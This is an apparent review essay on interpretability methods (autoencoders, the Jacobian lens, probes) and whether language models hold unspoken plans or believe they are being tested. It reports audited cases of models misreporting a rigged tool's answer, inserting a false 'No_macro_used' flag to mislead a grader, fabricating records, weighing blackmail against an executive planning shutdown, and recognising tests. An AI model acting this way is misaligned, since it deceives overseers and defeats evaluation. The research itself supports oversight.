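An activation could still have the content of a sentence without its wording, like Levelt's preverbal message. It would have to represent how things are related as well as which things are involved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, illustrate the difference with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They had another model answer questions about a text using either the NLA's description of that text or its description of a very similar text with a different answer. With the matching description,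 the correct answer was typically 2 to 3 times as probable at the warm start, and 3 to 11 times as probable within a few hundred training steps. The descriptions therefore contain more than a general topic. However, some questions covered simpler properties such as tense and sentiment, and all of them were about text the model under study had already read, not a sentence it was about to write.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pick out an activation without being right about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. The same problem affects the planned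 rhyme. The word "rabbit" might be enough to rebuild the activation whether the description includes an intention (Claude plans to end the line with "rabbit") or only an association (the carrot has reminded Claude of it).

A proof in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) implies that a high score alone can't show that a description means what it seems to mean. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "accept" and "refuse" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The score would be the same, but anyone who read the descriptions would be misled.

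### Editing the description

A better test is to edit the description, convert the edited version back into activations and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. They ran the verbalizer at the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for the planned rhyme. The description mentioned a joke or rhyme about a rabbit and included endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "He was a hungry rabbit". Opus wrote the same line as Haiku, ending in "rabbit".

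This looks like the broader idea of the line that the earlier rhyme experiments couldn't detect. Claude may have represented a hungry animal before choosing the words. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it could have made up suitable lines after detecting only a rabbit and a rhyme. The same description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which has nothing to do with the couplet.

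The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They put both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the results, and used it to steer the model at the newline.

With strong enough steering, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" were about equally common, and some completions were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer that Lindsey and colleagues had linked to planning.

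The word "rabbit" in the description therefore corresponds to something that influences the rhyme. The experiment doesn't test the rest of the description, because the edit changed little except the nouns. To test whether Claude had already planned what to say about the rabbit, researchers could keep that word, change "greedy" to "frightened", and see whether the line changed to match.

In a second experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the token that closed the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered at that token with the average difference between the original and edited versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction.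 This edit didn't add the answer it made more likely, whereas the edit in the rhyme experiment might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the situation that came before Claude's choice of number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output. Even if it is a belief, it is information about the world rather than an intention, since Claude could know that even numbers earn a reward without intending to give an even number. The descriptions presented Claude as considering both odd and even answers without having committed to either. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward, and it didn't seem to occur when the researchers used Claude's public interface.

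### The tool that gave the wrong answer

Deception is a useful test of timing because people who set out to deceive someone form that intention before they speak. While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers examined a case in which a user asked Claude to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

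According to the NLA's descriptions, Claude had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude misreported the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that Claude noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive the user.

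That is the more cautious reading, but the evidence for it is weak. Descriptions can miss a lot. In another of their experiments, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. So the lack of references to deception before the answer is little evidence that Claude had no plan. The references at the answer are also hard to interpret. By then the text contained both numbers, so the verbalizer may have received only a sign of a mismatch and described it as deception. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but doesn't test the claim about deception.

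Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar in Qwen3-8B. They gave it clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, such as looking up a missing identifier, and kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of the invented answer included phrases like "mock license records". In transcripts without an invention, only about 1% of descriptions suggested one. When the NLA described the average of several neighbouring activations, signs of fabrication became more common as the average covered more tokens, but only until it extended beyond the invented answer. Qwen therefore seems to represent the invention mostly while writing it, though this doesn't rule out a weaker sign beforehand.

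A case from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like a plan. Despite instructions not to use macros, the model used one and put `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. According to the descriptions, the flag was a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. This is a claim about what the flag was for, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of editing such descriptions only in the simpler case of odd and even numbers.

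### Right themes and wrong details

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain made-up claims about the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. About 64% of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28% about particular people, places or works and 24% about finer details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description got the subject right but included a source that wasn't in the text.

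Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore recommend looking for repeated themes instead of trusting individual claims. This approach helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before Claude used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Many described the user as really a speaker of another language, such as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

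The choice of language applies to a whole reply and is present before the reply starts, so this is good evidence that NLAs can detect something in advance. But "Russian" could be part of a plan for the reply or a mistaken belief about the user, and we can't infer the reply's message from its language.

The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly constant during training, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, which suggests that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the right subject, not by being true as such. For example, a claim that names the wrong Korean king is still informative if the text is about Korean kings.

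Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The descriptions could still get the theme right. Given a text about a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one of the NLAs correctly described a sentence giving someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names instead.

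These figures measure agreement with the source text. A correct claim about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported because the next words weren't in the source, so the figures don't show how often an NLA is wrong about a plan. But a plan is usually harder to check than the text, and there is no obvious reason to expect the verbalizer to describe plans more accurately.

### What happens after a false start?

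The warm start consists of another model's guesses, so researchers have tested how much the finished NLA depends on them. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible claims rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

The researchers worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. For one NLA, they asked Claude for its usual guesses. For the other, they asked for statements that were related to the text but false. Claude might attribute a Latin American textile tradition to Portuguese fishing villages, for example. At first, the false statements gave the reconstructor much less to work with, and its FVE on them was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary guesses. Reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap:

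| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training, 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. The ordinary NLA did better, but training made its claims less plausible. Another Claude model judged plausibility by whether a claim fit the text, which doesn't directly measure whether the claim is true of Qwen's activations.

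Training did remove some of what Claude had put in. In another version, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess. The verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same for every activation can't help tell them apart. A false statement can still help distinguish activations if it is related to the text.

The researchers suggest that the reconstructor may rely mostly on the few accurate parts of a description. Even when asked for falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last token correctly. When they trained an NLA only on the final part of Claude's guesses, which concerns this token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use.

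The experiment is clearly limited because it used one small, older model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 also makes far fewer implausible claims. In the discussion that followed, a reader asked what would happen with a warm start that contained no guesses. One of the researchers replied with a new NLA whose warm start was an attempt to quote the last 64 tokens. Its FVE began at 0.19, well below the usual 0.35, but also ended at 0.67. It imitated the source text instead of describing it, often with the right subject or tone but the wrong details.

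From the same model's activations, one NLA produces statements about a text, and another produces a passage that resembles the text. This is strong evidence that the method supplies the sentence form, since neither form can simply be what the activation contains. A description that mentions a plan may also reflect how the verbalizer was trained. For the warm start, Anthropic asked Claude what a model would expect to come next, so the verbalizer learned to write about expected continuations whether or not the model had settled on one.

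### Later methods

Some of these problems can be partly fixed. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor both the description and a noisy version of the activation, and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. In Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims. The descriptions became vague when they used it throughout training, so they applied it only for the last 50 steps, and the claims became more accurate.

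Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can reveal information that a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the information was in the text. Qwen had picked up more of it than its direct answers suggested.

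Researchers can also train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about an activation. They train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as what language a text is in. In principle, they could then ask it what a model is about to say. But the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles confidently made things up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an oracle trying to predict whether a model would answer A or B from activations at the tokens immediately before the answer. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Probes have predicted multiple-choice answers even earlier in other models, so the oracle may have missed information that was in the activations.

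Readable descriptions also do poorly at identifying what causes a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour against experiments. For example, to test the claim that renaming two parameters in a piece of code changes how often a model gives a wrong answer about it, researchers rename them, run the model again and check whether the error rate changes. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs didn't improve predictions in these tests over using the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

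Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation in at least one case, which is that the translation lost information present in the activations. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it, to show whether the hint had caused the answer. A probe could detect this in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions can distinguish a short true account of a conversation from several false ones that differ in one or two claims. Another model ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the transcript. A score of 0% means the ranking was no better than one made with a description of a different conversation, and 100% means it was perfect. With the transcript, the score was 92% to 100%. With the NLA's description, it was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma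 3 12B. An activation oracle's answer gave 19%, and a list of the words that the activation most favoured gave at most 7%. When the false accounts were of entirely different conversations, the methods that used Qwen's descriptions or activations scored 58% to 74%.

That distinction matters most for a sentence-level intention. A similar description taken from the receptionist just before she spoke would probably show that she was calling about an appointment. It would be much less reliable about whether she meant to tell the patient that the dentist had moved it or cancelled it.

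## Are a model's unspoken contents words or sentences?

Natural language autoencoders produce sentences whatever the activation contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method that instead turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens. The list has no grammar, so the method can't add any that the activation lacks or reveal any that it has.

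### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read an activation is to skip the remaining layers and convert it directly into scores for the next token, a method called the logit lens. In earlier layers this often produces nonsense, because the model hasn't yet put its information into the form that the last step needs. The method is also limited to the next token, so it can miss a word that the model represents but won't write until later, if at all.

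The Jacobian lens is meant to correct both problems. The researchers run the model on a text, pick an activation, and calculate how the final activations at that position and all later ones would respond to a tiny change in it. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They do this for many positions in a thousand texts and take the average for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

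Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is a position where it has an effect. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this average, rescale the result, and apply the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses to score tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The averaging is important because some effects of changing an activation are specific to one text. Suppose a model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Pushing its activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely here, but wouldn't in most other texts. The push should fairly consistently make "spider" a little more likely at some point, though. Over a thousand texts, the link with "8" mostly averages out and the link with "spider" remains. If "spider" then tops the list for some activation, the model is in a state that generally disposes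 it to write "spider", even if it isn't about to.

### Twenty-five words or one idea?

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. J-space consists of the activations formed by adding together a small number of these directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens's token lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few the next token replaces them. In the layers between, the lists include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

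The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, including speech. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, thought 25 contents was a lot, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. They suggested that many of the active words were aspects of a single state of mind.

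Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of 80 words and checked which of the words were active at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words Claude had already read were active at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category, such as animals, nearly the whole list became active within the first few items, including words Claude hadn't reached. A couple of dozen active words can therefore represent little more than the general idea of animals.

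A second commentary, by Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, questions whether the active words belong together. They accept that Claude has some representations that it can report and reason with, but say these could be separate items, each with its own causes and effects, rather than a unified stream. The best evidence of shared machinery is a group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one token to another. When researchers disabled these heads, about 1% of those in the middle layers, the rate at which Claude could name a concept they had planted fell from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads might carry only parts of J-space.

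### Holding a thought and using it

In one experiment, Claude had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the word "orange" ranked first in several layers. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". Claude copied the sentence correctly without mentioning fruit or arithmetic, so these contents were separate from the words it was writing.

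In a related test, the answer to a sum reached the top five at some point in 95% of trials, and in 72% when Claude also had to keep another concept in mind. "Concentrating" may be too strong a word, because just mentioning the fruit or the sum in the prompt made the target active in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. The target was active much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant, which is better evidence of control.

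The researchers also asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list just before the answer, and when they swapped the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". In seven other prompts, the user asked Claude to choose something without revealing it yet. Claude's eventual answer was typically at or near the top of the list while it was still reading the request. Jahrens and Martinetz's proof still holds because the text determines these activations, but Claude may differ from the older models that failed to keep a secret number. Seven prompts are too few to establish how reliably it keeps a choice.

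Swaps can also redirect reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the question about webs changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To check that J-space was responsible, the researchers made separate probes for the middle step and split each into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it made up only about 10–15% of the probe. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

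In a third commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers another explanation. The direction for "France" might already contain part of the direction for "Paris", so swapping countries would change the capital without any reasoning. But if that were the explanation, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should both work at the same depth in the network, and swapping the middle step takes effect about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive for Claude.

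The result was less clear when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the tests on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The test of holding a concept in mind replicated moderately well, the test of reporting one replicated only weakly, and the poetry and arithmetic tests did not replicate. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, and says the failures may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a weaker model. The poetry failure may have another cause, since earlier tests found that a different Qwen model barely uses the line break to plan a rhyme.

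Claude's J-space does seem to contain planned rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night," the word "fight" was active at the start of the next line, which ended "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that the whole line changes after such a swap, but in this example the researchers report a change only to the last two words. Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, the result is still evidence that the planned rhyme guides the wording before it, but it is no stronger evidence of a planned message than the "rabbit" experiments were.

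Another experiment found something closer to a decision. Claude saw a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and learned that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. Before the reply, words such as "repeat" were active in the happy version and words such as "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed Claude's choice. "Switch" describes what the reply should do without naming the letter, so this state is more than a prediction of the next token. But the reply was only one letter long, so the state had no other words to guide.

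### Fluent text without J-space

If J-space held the plan for every sentence, disabling it should make Claude incoherent. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens Claude was already likely to write next, to avoid just blocking those words. Claude still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before.

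Questions with an unstated middle step were affected most, with accuracy falling almost to zero under the heaviest version. Summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Maths problems were much less affected when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

Another experiment used passages in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in J-space made Claude say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But Claude still continued the passage in Spanish.

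This may mean that J-space contributes more to what a model says than to how it says it. That would explain why summaries got worse when grammar didn't, and it would resemble Levelt's distinction between forming a message and putting it into words. The match is rough, because translation also got worse, even though the source text supplies the message. The experiment also doesn't show that Claude can write without any plan, because the researchers removed ten directions when about 25 are usually active, spared the likely next words, and left everything outside J-space in place.

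Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test from research on people and animals, in which the learner has to connect two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that a sequence beginning with "violin" always ends with "river". In encouraging preliminary results, disabling J-space made it harder for Claude to supply the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. A state that guides a sentence would have to bridge gaps like this, though Claude could also do so by remembering "violin" without planning "river".

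### Who did what to whom?

Suppose a model is about to write that Alice lent Bob a book. The J-space part of its activation might be roughly

$$a_1 v_{\text{Alice}} + a_2 v_{\text{lend}} + a_3 v_{\text{Bob}} + a_4 v_{\text{book}},$$

where each $v$ is the direction for a word and each $a$ is its strength. A sum is the same in any order, so nothing here makes Alice the lender. If $a_1$ were larger than $a_3$, that might only be because the text mentioned Alice more recently. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: the parts of a thought must be connected in a way that distinguishes it from other thoughts with the same parts.

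Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how Claude relates these concepts. They think it's plausible that Claude gives its concepts roles or combines them into relations that the lens can't detect.

Even for a single word, the list doesn't always show what the model will do with it. In one experiment, Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it described or a different one. Removing "France" from the later layers of J-space made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. So the active word seems to be part of saying "France" in later layers, but in earlier layers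 it can help Claude avoid saying it.

Unspoken words are even harder to interpret in longer tasks. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. Words such as "leverage" and "threatening" were active before it replied, yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 replies. These words would fit a plan to blackmail the executive, an option Claude considered and rejected, or a recognition that the emails created an opportunity for blackmail.

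In a case like that of the rigged code tool, "hiding" was active in Claude Opus 4.6 before the tool had returned anything. The researchers attribute this to instructions that described tool calls as private, although it sounds like a plan to deceive.

The lens may be losing structure that the model has. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the real workspace, which J-space only approximates, could represent a dog differently depending on whether it does something or has something done to it, while the lens might produce "dog" in both cases. Such roles would be enough to identify Alice as the lender and Bob as the borrower, but not to represent "Alice lent Bob a book and Carol lent Dan a bike", because knowing that Alice and Carol were lenders and Bob and Dan were borrowers doesn't settle who borrowed from whom.

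J-space activity is concentrated on a few words, which Dehaene and Naccache see as a possible sign of symbols. They think human thought combines discrete symbols according to something like a grammar. But a system could have discrete symbols without a grammar for combining them, so the concentration is at most evidence for discrete symbols.

A word's position might supply some of what the list leaves out. A "poison" label on a bottle makes a complete claim, because its position shows what is poisonous. Something similar may happen when a user tells Claude that they have taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and that their pain is gone. "Unsafe" and "dangerous" were active before the user asked for anything. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the active words were "safe" and "safely". Only the dose differed, so the words were presumably about the dose. A single active word, together with the text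 that prompted it, may then function much like the thought that this dose is dangerous.

The prompt can also supply the relation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the same change made Claude give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. In the country trials, Claude evidently applied the relation in the question to the new country. But each prompt involved only one country, so Claude could not mix up the roles of two. A better test would use a sentence like "France sold grain to China" and change Claude's J-space to try to make it reverse the buyer and seller.

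When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. This is some evidence of order, since these are the steps of the calculation in the order Claude needs them. But it isn't evidence of sentence structure, because a claim about Alice and Bob needs all its parts to be connected at once.

### From words to phrases

Some of the missing structure is missing only because of which tokens the vocabulary happens to include. Qwen has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean?", and Nanda and colleagues found them active after ambiguous text. Steering against the directions for these tokens made Qwen less likely to detect ambiguity, such as the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". The finding is preliminary, and removing the directions without steering against them had little effect. If it holds up, a whole question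 can be one item in J-space, provided the vocabulary has a token for it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to get beyond single tokens. First, they averaged Claude's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words, which gave them directions for words longer than one token. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" direction changed Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. This method extends the list of concepts but doesn't connect them to each other.

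The second method, the oracle lens, represents an activation as a set of phrases. The researchers trained one model to convert a phrase into a direction, then froze it. They trained another to propose ten short phrases whose directions summed as closely as possible to an activation from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the first model is frozen, it can't learn to use invented claims, as an autoencoder's reconstructor might. After a rescaling, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations. The phrases for the executive's emails included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". Those for the Tylenol message included "and that's dangerous!"

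Unlike "blackmail", "blackmail him" identifies the executive as the victim. This is the most direct evidence of binding in these experiments, but it is weak. The training phrases came from a model's own replies, so the oracle might propose normal word combinations even if the activation contained only their separate parts. The direction for "blackmail him" might also be almost the same as the one for "he blackmails me". Researchers could check this with two sets of emails that differ only in who is blackmailing whom.

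A comparison of the Jacobian lens with natural language autoencoders suggests what single words can miss. An AI investigator used one tool or the other to assess claims about what Claude was representing in six transcripts. It did about equally well with both tools on four transcripts. On the transcript where a hidden formula rewarded even numbers, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder. The lens produced the word "reward", but the investigator had to establish whether Claude registered that its answer had achieved the hidden goal. The autoencoder had an advantage, however, because its own descriptions had helped determine which claims counted as correct.

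The oracle lens also produced two kinds of phrase. At most tokens, the phrases looked like predictions of the coming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar places, they were often comments on the situation, such as "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing an AI system's shutdown. Haiku wrote no such comments when the researchers let it continue the text from those places. If the comments are accurate, some unspoken contents are complete propositions, but these are about what is happening to Claude, not what it is going to say.

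## Can a model believe it is being tested without saying so?

Researchers have studied "this is a test" more than any other unspoken comment a model might make on its own situation. Developers test models before release, often in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a scenario as invented may behave differently than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. It can make test results hard to use. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

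A state with the content "I am being tested" would be a belief, since it concerns how things are. Suppose the receptionist suspects that the patient is really an inspector checking how the practice treats people on the phone. She might still say the same fifteen words. Her suspicion is evidence about her intentions only if it changes what she sets out to do, for instance if she decides to apologise for the inconvenience because she thinks someone is scoring her.

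A model's belief that it is being tested is still a useful case, because "this is a test" is a whole proposition. If a model can represent that proposition when the text doesn't contain it, its unspoken states can have at least the kind of content that an intention for a sentence would need. A representation of the word "test" would not show this, since the word could be active only because it appears in the text.

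### What models represent and what they mention

How often a model mentions testing is a poor guide to whether it can recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use. The rate also depends on how a model words its replies. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned testing about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's audit, but *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

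Probes avoid the problem by reading activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built one for Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model questions such as whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, supplied "yes" as the answer in one copy and "no" in the other, and took the average difference between the activations. They then used this direction to score prompts that another research group had labelled as coming from testing or from real use. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test prompt gets a higher score than a random real one:

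$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{test}}) > s(x_{\text{real}})\big).$$

The probe scored 0.816, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A random direction scored 0.517, and using only a prompt's length or its number of special characters scored just under 0.6. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four sets of deception tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of each set as tests. They suggest that such tests may already look artificial to models.

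In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models represent with what they write. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real conversations from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from that test, another model labelled at least 93.9% of each model's replies as showing no sign of evaluation awareness.

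The probe's ratings don't establish that these models usually know they are being tested and don't say so. The prompts it rated as most test-like were barely more likely to produce a mention of testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in size, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well. This is partly because so few replies mentioned testing that there was little for any probe to predict. The probe may also have been detecting something other than a belief about being tested.

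Heidari and colleagues found the same kind of signal in OLMo 3 models before any training as chatbots. At that stage a model only continues text, and telling a maths benchmark from a conversation helps it predict what comes next. It could therefore represent that a text comes from a benchmark without representing anything about itself, including that it is being tested, just as someone can recognise a question from an old exam without thinking that they are sitting the exam.

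### Recognising an exam by its layout

A probe might be detecting only the layout of a question. Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, often with four lettered options, while real users write more loosely. A probe that learned only this difference would look very accurate on most of the available data. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that maths questions from real users sometimes scored as tests, and their checks on length and special characters don't rule out the influence of other layout features.

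Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by collecting four kinds of prompt: ordinary benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests that another model had rewritten to look like benchmark questions, and casual opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova trained two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, one using only the first two kinds, as is usual, and the other using all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

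| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it, so it wasn't responding to style.

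Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that the model represents context separately from format, but the result may not support that. The casual test prompts were single lines of everyday dialogue that would give a reader no reason to suspect a test. A probe that gets all of them right has probably learned to recognise the collection they came from. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against the usual probes than for the improved one.

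The criticism applies only partly to the other two studies. Both trained their probes on statements about being tested, so the probes couldn't have learned exam layout from their training examples. But both studies relied partly on comparisons between benchmarks and real conversations, and differences in layout could still have affected those scores.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that models also rely on layout when asked directly whether a transcript came from a test. Of the 37 open models they tested, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts the best score was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

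Nayan and colleagues found that rewording questions affected their probes less than it affected the models' answers. When they reworded a set of questions about whether a prompt came from testing, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe they had trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on the new versions. The model's activations evidently kept information that its answers didn't reflect. However, the rewording preserved each question's meaning, so the probe may have been detecting subject matter that happened to correlate with one label.

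Nayan and colleagues compared six measurements across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. How well a model judged transcripts was almost unrelated to how well a probe could read its activations. If all these measurements reflected one underlying belief, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the others.

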